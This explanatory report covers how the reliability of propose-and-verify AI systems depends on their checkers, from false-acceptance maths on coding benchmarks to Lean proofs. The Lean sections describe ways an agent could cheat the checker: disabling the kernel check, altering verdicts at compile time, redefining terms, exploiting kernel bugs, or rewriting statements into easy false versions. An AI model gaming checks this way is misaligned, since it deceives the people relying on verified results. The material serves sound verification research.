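# Propose-and-verify AI agents: how their reliability depends on the checker

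## How a checker's errors limit what more attempts can achieve

Generating more candidates raises coverage, the chance that at least one of them is right. The checker still has to pick out a correct one, and its error rates stay the same however many candidates there are. A short formula connects those error rates to the success of the whole system.

### The success formula and its ceiling

On a single task, each candidate from the generator is right with probability p, independently of the others. The checker accepts a right candidate with probability t (the true acceptance rate) and a wrong one with probability f (the false acceptance rate). The chance that a candidate is right and passes is a = tp. The chance that a candidate passes, whether right or wrong, is s = a + f(1 − p), where the second term is the chance that it is wrong but passes.

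The system draws N candidates and submits one at random from those that passed. If none passed, it submits nothing, which counts as a failure. At least one candidate passes with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. Any candidate that passed is right with probability a/s, however many others passed alongside it. Multiplying the two gives

success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026, Microsoft Research India) proves this formula and extends it to mixtures of several generators. As N grows, the second factor approaches 1, so the success rate approaches a/s, which is the precision, the share of accepted candidates that are right. This limit is the precision ceiling.

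A system that stops at the first accepted candidate has the same ceiling, because that candidate is also right with probability a/s. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives this result from Bayes' rule and adds that such a system needs 1/s draws on average. Stopping early therefore does not reduce accuracy. In Iyengar's replays on programming problems, a system that stopped early succeeded as often as one that followed a fixed plan and spent 5 to 25% less.

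Suppose the checker accepts 90% of correct candidates and 5% of wrong ones. The table shows the formula's results for an easier task, where one candidate in five is correct, and a harder task, where one in fifty is correct.

| Candidates drawn | Coverage, p = 0.2 | Success, p = 0.2 | Coverage, p = 0.02 | Success, p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 67% | 58% | 10% | 8% |
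| 10 | 89% | 75% | 18% | 13% |
| 20 | 99% | 81% | 33% | 20% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 82% | 87% | 27% |

With the same checker, the share of submitted answers that are correct can reach at most about 82% on the easier task and about 27% on the harder one. On the harder task, 100 candidates very probably include a right answer, but the system still submits a wrong one nearly three times out of four.

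The odds that an accepted candidate is right equal the odds before checking, p/(1 − p), multiplied by t/f, which is 18 here. Checking therefore raises the odds from 1:4 to 18:4 on the easier task, and from 1:49 to 18:49 on the harder one. A checker that looks strict can still be far too lenient for a task on which wrong candidates outnumber right ones by 49 to 1. On the harder task, reducing f helps more than raising t. Raising t from 0.9 to 1 lifts the ceiling only from 27% to 29%, while cutting f from 5% to 0.5% lifts it to 79%.

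If f is zero, s equals a and the ceiling is 1. The probability of success becomes 1 − (1 − tp)^N, which approaches 1 as N grows, as long as t and p are both above zero. False rejections then only add time, unless the checker rejects every right answer to a task, which makes t zero. With t = 0.9 and p = 0.02, the probability of success reaches 84% after 100 candidates and exceeds 99.9% after 500. Halving t would roughly double the number of candidates needed.

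The ceiling is hard to see when the system makes few attempts. With a single candidate, a false acceptance doesn't lower the success rate, because a wrong candidate fails whether or not the system submits it. False acceptances lower the rate only when an accepted wrong candidate can displace an accepted right one. Iyengar shows that the loss, relative to a checker with the same t and no false acceptances, is at most Nf(1 − p). If f is one in a thousand, ten candidates lose at most one percentage point. In the easier example above, three candidates give 43% success, against 45% for a checker that never accepts a wrong answer, so a trial with three attempts per task would show little difference between the two checkers. With twenty candidates, the figures are 81% and 98%.

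Benchmark tasks vary in difficulty, so the formula has to be applied to each task before the results are averaged. If half of a benchmark's tasks resemble the easier example and half the harder one, the average ceiling is 54%. Putting the average p of 0.11 into the formula gives 69%, which is much too high. Iyengar found the same distortion in measured coverage. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would cover 96% of them. The measured solve rates imply 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

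The derivation also assumes that candidates are independent once the task is fixed. Near-duplicate answers break that assumption, and Iyengar lists them as an unmodelled source of error, especially at large N.

### When a false acceptance carries a cost

So far a wrong submission has counted the same as no submission, but in practice a program that passes its tests and then fails in use can be worse than an admission of failure. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, examined this case on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming tasks. HumanEval has a modest number of tests per task, and an extended version, HumanEval+, adds many more. The researchers used the original tests as the checker and the extended tests as ground truth, so a program that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones was a false acceptance.

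One such program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted every number to an integer. It passed the original tests, which contained only integers, but failed when the extended tests included decimals.

The team sampled at least 200 programs per task from each model, then repeated the experiment with 50 per task on MBPP, another set of simple programming problems. Among the programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. This limits what resampling can achieve, because if a weak model's accepted programs are right less often than a strong model's first attempts, no number of attempts lets the weak model catch up. This was true of several models in the study when compared with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, but these were not rare. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks analysed, fewer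 than 90% of accepted programs were right.

The researchers then added a penalty for false acceptances. A right submission earned 1 point, a false acceptance lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points, and finding no passing program within the allowed attempts earned nothing. Even with no penalty for computation, the best number of attempts was often below 10. When a false acceptance lost 4 points, the best number was at most 5 for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown. When the penalty was high enough, the system did best by not attempting the tasks at all.

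Programs accepted on later attempts are more likely to be wrong because the tasks still open by then are mostly hard ones. Easy tasks tend to yield a passing program within a few attempts and drop out. Right programs are scarce on the hard tasks that remain, so an acceptance is more likely to be false. Each draw is still independent of the last, and the tenth attempt at a given task is no more likely to be wrong than the first.

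A simplified model in the same paper shows how fast this happens. It uses values observed for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. Easy tasks make up 58% of the total and the generator solves them 87% of the time per attempt. It solves the remaining hard tasks 13% of the time. The checker accepts every right program and a quarter of wrong ones. Working the model through gives these chances for each attempt, given that all earlier ones ended in rejection:

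| Attempt | Share of open tasks that are hard | Chance of accepting a right program | Chance of accepting a wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 83% | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 97% | 15% | 21% |

The system should make at most two attempts if a false acceptance does as much harm as a right answer does good, one if it does twice as much harm, and none if it does ten times as much.

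If a right answer earns 1 point and a false acceptance loses C points, accepting a candidate raises the expected score only when precision exceeds C/(1 + C). For C = 4, the threshold is 80%. In the first example, the easier task has a precision ceiling of 82%, just above the threshold, but the harder task has a ceiling of 27%, well below it.

The optimal number of attempts varied considerably between models. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share of false acceptances rose steeply with the number of attempts. For the Code Llama models and Cohere's Command models it rose slowly, so many more attempts were worthwhile when the penalty for mistakes was low. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference. They also do not establish how much harm a false acceptance does in any real deployment, so "fewer than 10" is a finding about these tests and models. The downward bend itself requires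 only a mix of easy and hard tasks, a checker that accepts some wrong answers, and a large enough penalty for accepting them.

### Coverage of 98% and success of 43%

Iyengar's paper, from October 2026, tests the formula on a wider range of material. It uses public collections of model outputs, covering 26 models and 175 complete agent systems, rather than generating new candidates. Its practical aim is a planner that uses a small labelled pilot to divide a budget between generating and checking.

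| Benchmark | Tasks | Samples per task | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 128 | 10,000 | Simulated checker; majority vote |
| CodeContests (competitive programming) | 140 | 10,000 | Simulated checker; public tests |
| HumanEval | 164 | 50–1,000 | Original tests |
| MBPP | 399 | 20–50 | Original tests |
| MATH-500 and GPQA (mathematics and graduate-level science) | 500 and 646 | 100 | Eight LLM judges; 19 reward models |
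| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 492 | 22 | A language model scoring each repair |
| SWE-bench Verified, pool of 175 systems | 500 | 1 per system | None, coverage only |

The extended tests again serve as ground truth for the two HumanEval-style benchmarks. For CodeContests, Iyengar ran 80,403 programs, using the tests published with each problem as the checker and the full test set as ground truth.

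The gap is widest on MATH, where coverage reaches 98% with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the generator, while majority voting stays near 43%. The samples come from Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024). Their paper, *Large Language Monkeys*, had already reported the same pattern. In that paper, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44% as samples per problem increased from 100 to 10,000, but the largest improvement from either voting or a reward model (a model trained to score answers) was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

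Majority voting submits the most common final answer. Extra samples identify the generator's most likely answer more reliably, which helps only on problems where that answer is right. If it is wrong, taking ten thousand samples makes a wrong submission almost certain. A right answer that appears 3 times in 10,000 adds to coverage but does not change the result of the vote.

The 98% may overstate how many problems were really solved, because coverage on MATH counts a candidate as right if its final answer matches the reference, whatever the reasoning. With 10,000 tries, some answers will match by luck. Brown and colleagues report that Pythia-160M, a tiny model that answers 0.27% of MATH problems correctly on a single try, reaches 57% coverage after 10,000. It is hard to believe that this model can solve more than half of the problems in any useful sense. Part of the gap between 98% and 43%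 may therefore come from answers that a careful checker should reject.

Adding a second generator helps less than it would if models failed independently, because different models tend to fail on the same problems. On MATH, the solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B correlate at 0.80 across problems, and on 38 of the 128 problems, each model succeeds in less than 5% of attempts. Mixing the two adds 1.6 points of coverage, compared with about 5 if their failures were independent. On SWE-bench Verified, 26 of the 500 issues remain unresolved by any of the 175 agent systems.

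Iyengar tested how well the formula predicts success at untried budgets by fitting it to a few dozen samples per task and comparing its forecasts with those of a power law, a curve that keeps rising. With the simulated checker, the formula missed by 1.9 percentage points on average and the power law by 7.6, at budgets of up to 8,192 samples. This test favored the formula, because the simulated checker behaves as the formula assumes. With real tests as the checker, the formula had only a small lead, missing by 2.1 points against the power law's 2.8 on CodeContests and by 1.7 against 2.1 on HumanEval. For coverage alone, the power law was slightly better. These data do show a ceiling, but the formula doesn't forecast success precisely, because t and f vary from task to task and a pilot measures them poorly.

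### Why stronger generators get more wrong answers accepted

Stroebl and colleagues found that answers that pass the checker are more likely to be wrong when they come from a weaker model. Iyengar, using the same HumanEval samples, found that the checker accepts a larger share of a stronger model's wrong answers. HumanEval's original tests accept 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. The rank correlation between a model's ability and the share of its wrong programs that are accepted is 0.97 across 17 models on HumanEval and 0.95 across 10 models on MBPP.

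The two findings sound contradictory partly because researchers use "false positive rate" for two quantities with different denominators. Stroebl and colleagues measure the fraction of accepted answers that are wrong, while Iyengar measures the fraction of wrong answers that the tests accept.

Bayes' rule shows how both can be true. This example assumes a weak generator that is right 10% of the time, a strong one that is right 90% of the time, and a checker that accepts every right answer. The generators' accuracies are illustrative, but the false acceptance rates are measured.

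- Of 1,000 answers from the weak generator, 100 are right and pass. Of the 900 wrong ones, 1.5% pass, or about 14. Precision is 100 out of 114, or 88%.
- Of 1,000 answers from the strong generator, 900 are right and pass. Of the 100 wrong ones, 31% pass, or 31. Precision is 900 out of 931, or 97%.

The checker is twenty times as likely to accept a mistake from the strong generator, but the strong generator makes so few mistakes that its accepted answers are still more reliable. No checker could reverse this ranking in this example. Even if a checker accepted every answer, the strong generator's precision would be 90%.

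That result is reassuring only because the strong generator is working on tasks it finds easy. If it were right on only 10% of tasks and the false acceptance rate stayed at 31%, precision would drop to 26%. The false acceptance rate was measured on short Python functions and may differ on harder work. Still, people use many attempts mainly when single attempts usually fail, which is when the rise in false acceptances does the most harm.

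Better models make mistakes that are harder to catch. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as checkers, pairing 15 generators with 15 checkers. On mathematics problems, the open model Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison included only problems that every generator had answered wrongly at least once, so the gap was not due to the strong models failing on different problems. The strong models' wrong answers were harder to fault because they tended to contain one early mistake, such as a missed case, followed by consistent reasoning to a wrong conclusion, while weak generators contradicted themselves or made visible slips. Test suites plausibly have a similar weakness, since a program that fails only on unusual inputs will pass any suite that leaves those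 inputs out.

An operator can correct for some of this if the checker returns a score. Iyengar compared wrong MATH-500 answers from the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, scored by 19 reward models. At a fixed passing score, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under 16 of the 19. Iyengar then reset the passing score for each generator so that 90% of its right answers passed, and the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under only 9 of the 19, about what chance would give. The reward models had been giving higher scores to all the larger model's answers, right or wrong. A pass/fail test suite has no passing score to adjust, so the only remedy is better tests. With either kind of checker, a false acceptance rate measured with last year's generator may be badly out of date for this year's.

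### Submitting the top-scored candidate

Many systems submit the candidate with the highest score, a method known as best-of-N, instead of choosing at random among accepted candidates. The ceiling then depends on how often the highest-scoring candidates are correct, and the averages t and f no longer determine it.

Sort the possible scores into bins from lowest to highest. For each bin b, let r_b be the chance that a candidate falls in it and c_b the chance that a candidate falls in it and is right. Let R_b be the chance that a candidate falls in bin b or any lower one. The best of N candidates lies in bin b with probability R_b^N − R_(b−1)^N, and it is then right with probability c_b/r_b. Iyengar's formula adds these up:

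success = Σ over b of (R_b^N − R_(b−1)^N) × c_b/r_b

As N grows, the best candidate almost always comes from the top bin, so success approaches the precision of that bin alone.

An invented example shows how much this can change. Suppose 20% of candidates are right (p = 0.2), and two scorers each put 90% of right candidates and 5% of wrong ones above the passing mark. Choosing at random among accepted candidates then has a ceiling of 82% with either scorer. Both scorers also place 10% of right candidates in a top bin, but the first places 0.1% of wrong candidates there and the second places 2%. Under best-of-N, as the number of candidates grows, success approaches 96% with the first scorer and 56% with the second. With the second, success peaks at about 72% near 14 candidates and then falls, because the system becomes more likely to select a wrong answer with an excellent score. With three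 candidates, success is about 44% with either scorer.

Dorner and colleagues put this in terms of the ROC curve, which plots the true acceptance rate against the false acceptance rate as the passing score moves from strict to lenient. Near the origin, where the checker accepts almost nothing, the slope of the curve is the ratio t/f for the strictest passing scores. They prove that the best-of-N ceiling is the ordinary precision ceiling with that slope in place of t/f. If some passing score admits a share of the right answers and no wrong ones, the ceiling is 1. They also give an exact expression for any N of 2 or more:

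success = 1 − (1 − p) × N × ∫ ψ(F)^(N−1) dF, with ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F))

Here F runs from 0 to 1, T(F) is the height of the ROC curve, and ψ(F) is the chance that a random candidate scores below the corresponding mark. A wrong candidate wins only if all N − 1 others score below it, and the integral adds up the ways this can happen. Success can fall with more candidates, as it did with the second invented scorer, only if the ROC curve is not concave, meaning that candidates in some band of scores are less likely to be right than those in a lower band.

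Small trials are also a poor guide to the success rate that many attempts will eventually reach. The gain from a second candidate depends on the area under the whole curve, which equals the chance that a random right answer outscores a random wrong one. The eventual success rate depends only on the curve's shape near the origin. Dorner and colleagues prove that results up to any fixed N are compatible, to within an arbitrarily small margin, with eventual success rates of either 0% or 100%. In their experiments on grade-school mathematics with small Qwen and Llama models, different checkers gave almost the same results on one problem with up to three candidates, then diverged. Over the whole test set, a 4-billion-parameter checker and a 32-billion-parameter checker performed similarly at small budgets but diverged at larger ones.

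If the curve is concave, retrying until an answer clears a strict passing score is at least as accurate as drawing a fixed batch and taking the highest-scoring answer (best-of-N), for the same average number of draws. Any advantage disappears as the number of draws grows, because both methods approach the same limit. Best-of-N remains popular partly because the number of draws is known in advance and they can run in parallel.

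Choosing the candidate with the highest score works better than relying on a plain accept/reject verdict in some subjects but not others. Iyengar tested Weaver, a score that combines many weak checkers. On MATH-500, submitting the candidate with the highest Weaver score succeeded 86 to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% when LLM judges selected the candidate. On the GPQA science questions, the same method succeeded only about 43% of the time, compared with 46 to 49% for a single judge call.

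### Old generators and newer evidence

Most of the generators behind these numbers date from 2024 or earlier. Vicuna-7B, Llama 3 and GPT-4o are far less capable than current systems, and short Python exercises no longer separate the best models. The 31% false acceptance rate, the 43% for majority voting and the advice to stop before ten attempts all come from particular models on particular tests, and these numbers could be higher or lower today. The formula still caps success at a/s for any generator, however capable, on a task it sometimes gets wrong if the checker's false acceptance rate is above zero.

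More recent work on software repair suggests that fixed tests still accept many wrong answers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports an audit in which stronger test suites rejected 19.71% of patches that had previously passed, and a top score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%. If the stronger suites made no errors, the original tests had a precision of about 80% on those patches, and resampling against the original tests would not have improved that precision.

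Stronger test suites also contain errors. *SWE-ABS* (2026), which adds adversarial tests to SWE-bench Verified, found by manual inspection that the tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the reference solution, so they could reject a patch that solved the problem another way. It also examined 100 patches that the original tests had accepted and the new ones rejected, and classed 47% as logic errors and 35% as incomplete fixes that handled the main case but missed edge cases. Stroebl and colleagues had found the same two kinds of mistake when they read ten falsely accepted programs from much weaker models.

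## Proof assistants as checkers

A proof assistant is a program that checks each step of a formal proof against fixed rules of logic. Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the most popular one among mathematicians. Of all the checkers that AI agents use, it comes closest to a false acceptance rate of zero. That rate covers only whether the proof establishes the formal statement, so someone still has to check that the statement means what the mathematician intended.

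### What the kernel checks

The author first writes the theorem as a formal statement. Lean treats this statement as a type, which is a precise description of a kind of object. It treats a proof as an object of that type, called a proof term. For example, a proof of "A and B implies B and A" is a function that takes a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B and returns the pair in the opposite order.

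People and language models rarely write large proof terms directly. They write tactics, which are commands that simplify a goal, apply a known theorem or search for a short argument, and Lean builds the term from them. A small component called the kernel then computes the term's type and accepts the proof if that type matches the statement. Errors in a tactic or in a language model's output don't cause the kernel to accept an invalid proof, because it checks only the finished term.

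Most proofs also use Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that Mathlib contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions.

An author can leave a gap in a proof with the keyword "sorry", or add new axioms, so a reviewer must also check which assumptions a theorem relies on. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) list several other ways an agent might cheat: switching off the kernel check, running code during compilation to alter the verdict, or redefining a term so that the statement becomes trivial. Their benchmark uses Comparator, a tool from the organisation that develops Lean. Comparator compiles the submission in a sandbox, requires the statement and all its definitions to match a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and replays the whole proof through the kernel.

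### Why retries are safe, and one exception

Suppose one attempt in 10,000 at a hard theorem contains a correct argument, and the agent manages to write half of those arguments in Lean. If the checker never accepts a wrong proof, about 60,000 attempts give the agent a 95% chance of proving the theorem, and any proof it submits is correct. If the checker accepted 1% of wrong candidates, at most 0.5% of the accepted proofs would be correct.

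The kernel has had bugs, though. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check certain arguments in one kind of nested definition. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows. The original proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written kernel, because of an unrelated bug in nanoda. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report.

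Once a generator finds a bug of this kind, it can use the bug to prove any statement, true or false, so the effect is not like a small, constant false acceptance rate. Long searches by capable agents are also more likely to find such bugs.

Lean's developers responded by adding more kernels. The most notable one described in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) is con-leche, which Anthropic's Claude models wrote under heavy human supervision. It comes with a formal proof that everything it accepts has a model in set theory, which rules out programming mistakes in the checking algorithm. A compiler bug could still let a false proof through, so the developers also made con-ron, a version written in Rust, and proved that it follows the same algorithm. A false proof could pass both versions only by exploiting a fault in each.

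### Proofs too long to read

Reliable checking has allowed AI systems to produce proofs that no referee could read in full. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, has 500,000 lines and took people about 20 work-years. According to Hales, Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, with 13 million lines that AI had generated in 11 days. OpenAI had released Lean proofs for ten open problems in August, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026). OpenAI then released a 230,000-line proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time when an external force acts on the fluid.

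On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics, as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on four grounds:

- The formal statement comes from Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
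- Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several kernels, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at Waterloo, ran a separate check and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that nanoda found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations the theorems depend on. Explaining the proof is taking longer. The central inequality in his 265-page guide, a working draft, still depends on thirteen hypotheses that the guide does not prove.

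Prose proofs from similar systems have been less dependable. In October, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, only some of which included Lean code. Three have since been withdrawn over a sign error, and none of those three included Lean code.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. Someone might translate it into Lean like this:

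`∀ x y z n : ℕ, n > 2 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n`

The line compiles and looks right, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers, written ℕ, include 0. Setting x, y and z to 0 and n to 3 gives 0 + 0 = 0. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, points out this flaw in a near-identical version. An agent asked to prove or disprove the statement could finish at once, and the kernel would be right to accept the disproof. That disproof would have no bearing on the real theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. Requiring x, y and z to be greater than 0 fixes the statement.

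The opposite mistake makes a statement trivially true. If its hypotheses contradict each other, no case satisfies them, so any conclusion follows.

Retries can't correct either mistake, because every attempt works on the same faulty statement. If the agent is allowed to rewrite the statement between attempts, retries can make things worse, because the agent is most likely to prove the faulty versions that happen to be easy.

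A Lean expert would spot the Fermat error quickly, but some statements are harder to check because they rest on thousands of lines of new definitions. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. According to Xena, about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the formal statement means, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the 26 sporadic groups, the theorem's exceptional cases. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This evidence is reasonable because many errors in the definitions would make the theorem false, but an error that made it easier to prove would go unnoticed.

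Sometimes the formal theorem is a smaller result than the paper's main theorem. Of the 290 OpenAI papers that came with Lean code, Xena counts around 38 whose code does not state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proves the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean" could easily think it does.

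### How often the translation is wrong

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often translations into Lean compile without being faithful, using 227 statements from university textbooks. They counted a translation as faithful if it compiled and two LLM judges each gave it at least 9 out of 10. An agent built on GPT-5.2, which could revise its work using Lean's error messages, produced translations that compiled for 87.2% of the statements but counted as faithful for only 57.7%. Human reviewers read every translation that compiled but was rejected by the judges, and confirmed that real errors accounted for at least 23.8 percentage points of the 29.5-point gap.

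Lean's error messages accounted for most of the agent's improvement in compilation, but nearly half of the extra translations that compiled failed the test of whether they kept the original meaning. An agent can remove an error message by changing what the statement means.

Newer models do much better on this material. GPT-5.2, acting as the judge, accepted 83% of single-try translations from each of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and 21% of its own. A further review of the 54 compiling translations that GPT-5.2 rejected found only 4 real errors. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two reviewers, so it was partly judging its own work, although Zhang and colleagues had validated the procedure against human labels from the earlier agent.

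Research-level statements remain harder to translate faithfully. In *Turing Agent*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested their system on 143 theorems from recent papers in theoretical computer science. Depending on the underlying model, 97% to 99% of the translations compiled, but GPT-6.1 Sol judged only 57% to 62% to be faithful. The textbook study used different models, so the harder material may explain only part of the gap between the two studies.

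### Checking what a statement means

Turing Agent separates translating a theorem from proving it. One agent writes the formal statement and any new definitions, and Lean checks that they compile. The agent then compares them with the original text, looking for changes in the assumptions, the conclusion, the range of each variable, or the order of "for all" and "there exists". It revises the statement until both checks pass. The statement then stays fixed while other agents work on the proof.

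Those agents can split the theorem into smaller claims only after Lean verifies that the claims together imply it. They request a review of meaning when a definition or assumption is unclear, because reviewing every claim would take too many resources. At the end, an independent kernel checks the complete proof, and a review agent compares it with the original argument.

Turing Agent used this process to finish three Lean proofs that OpenAI had left incomplete, one of which has 108 intermediate results. Another of the three shows why a person should still read the final statement. The problem's title refers to number systems of "every positive characteristic", in which adding 1 to itself enough times gives 0. Chen and colleagues state in their description that the verified theorem covers characteristic zero, where this never happens.

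Another approach tests a formal statement by checking what follows from it. In *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026), a language model writes probes, statements that should or should not follow from the original theorem, and Lean tries to derive each one from the formal version. The faulty Fermat statement implies that 0³ + 0³ differs from 0³, but the real theorem does not, so that probe would expose the mistake.

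On a benchmark of 2,183 pairs of informal and formal statements, the method accepted about 10% of unfaithful translations, compared with 37% for an LLM judge, and rejected 3% of faithful ones. However, a language model also translates the probes into Lean, so a misunderstanding that affects both the statement and its probes could go undetected. In all these systems, the kernel's near-perfect check depends on how a person or a language model first interprets ordinary text.

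### A proved theorem with a faulty written proof

A Lean proof can be valid even when the argument in the paper it accompanies is wrong, though people often take it as confirmation of the paper. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative between −1 and 1. Asked to write this argument in Lean, the model instead used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof.

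Bastounis and colleagues also found more technical mismatches between the written proof and the Lean code in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest result in the Lean code needs five and is therefore weaker. They do not claim that the paper's estimate is false. They conclude that the Lean code establishes the final theorem, but that the written proof still needs ordinary review.

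They also prove that no computer program can correctly resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often translations of ordinary papers fail.

Experts judged that *LeanSide* (2026), a system that checks students' proofs, unfaithfully translated 18 of 1,038 correct steps (1.7%) and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (19%) into Lean. Translation was therefore less reliable on the incorrect steps, where students most need an accurate check. In 12 cases, the student's error, such as a missing transpose that left two matrices with incompatible sizes, prevented the Lean statement from compiling, so the system corrected the error without being asked.

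Formalisation can also expose such errors if someone records where the Lean proof departs from the text. Zeilberger (2026) reported that Google DeepMind's collection of formalised papers had revealed a faulty step in one of his published proofs and provided an easy fix. The lemma was true, and he suspected that the referees had read the passage too quickly because they believed the lemma.

### Open problems with nothing to run

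For some open problems, a solution is a concrete object, such as a graph or a polynomial, that a program can test. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that most open problems instead require a proof of a general statement, which leaves no such object to test. Even when a problem does require an object, a program can confirm that a proposed example works, but the task can't be completed if no example exists. FrontierMath: Open Problems, an earlier benchmark, estimated that 10 to 40% of its own problems were unsolvable for this reason.

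FrontierMath Erdős states 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős in Lean, and accepts a proof of either the conjecture or its negation. In September 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68 with a budget of $300 per problem. The other four models tested resolved none.

In further attempts, GPT-6 Astra resolved one conjecture all six times and two others in one of three attempts each, so retrying made the difference for those two. Five conjectures were resolved in total. Another 172 completed attempts on 56 conjectures failed. The computation cost over $220,000, but no failed attempt could lead to a false claim of success.

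Scores based on Lean proofs may understate a model's mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument but be unable to write it in Lean, particularly if Mathlib lacks the background results. Some questions are also ambiguous before anyone formalises them. For example, Erdős problem 741 uses the word "density", which has several precise meanings. An earlier AI system disproved the claim under one reading and proved it under another, while a third reading remains open.

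The finite-field Kakeya problem shows how a testable construction can lead to a general theorem. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the aim is to make it as small as possible. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for programs that score well, found a general construction in three dimensions. A scoring program can test a construction only for the field sizes it runs on, so Deep Think, another Google DeepMind system, wrote a proof that the construction works in general and derived a formula for its size. A third system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean. In four and five dimensions, the mathematicians had to check the proofs by hand.

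### More mathematics, and programs too

That work dates from 2025, before automatic translation of whole proofs into Lean became practical. Hales reports that in May 2026 a group at Meta formalised large parts of 26 mathematics textbooks. Tau Ceti, the AI-generated library that contains Axiom's theorem on simple groups, had passed 3 million lines by October, more than Mathlib's 2.5 million. De Moura says the current way of running external kernels will not scale to the libraries of a billion lines or more that some people now propose.

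Faster growth also means more definitions that no expert has read. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalisation but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. Their concern also matters for checking, because an error in a shared definition can change the meaning of every theorem that uses it.

Lean can also check software, by proving that a program meets a formal specification for every input, including those that a test suite leaves out. *VeriBench*, by Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, asks coding agents to turn Python programs into Lean code with tests, specifications and theorems. The *veribench launch* post gives an example of Lean code that compiles without being proved correct. Its addition function passes a few tests and comes with named theorems, but has "sorry" in place of the proofs of its key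 claims. Even a complete proof would establish only that the program meets its specification, so programmers have to get the specification right, just as mathematicians have to get the statement right.

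## Tests, scoring programs and simulators as checkers

A test suite runs a program on a limited set of inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. A scoring program measures a candidate and returns a number, and a simulator computes how a candidate performs in a model of some process. Like proof assistants, these checkers work by running code, but they usually examine only some of the cases that matter, or measure a stand-in for the real goal. Wrong answers can therefore pass, and a system that keeps searching for higher scores is likely to find them.

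### AlphaEvolve's cycle

AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that found the Kakeya construction, improves programs by scoring them over and over. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is a scoring program that AlphaEvolve can't modify. Georgiev and colleagues describe a cycle with four steps:

1. AlphaEvolve picks some of the better-scoring programs found so far.
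2. A language model rewrites parts of them to make new programs, called mutations.
3. The evaluator runs each new program and gives it a score.
4. The higher-scoring programs become the starting material for the next cycle.

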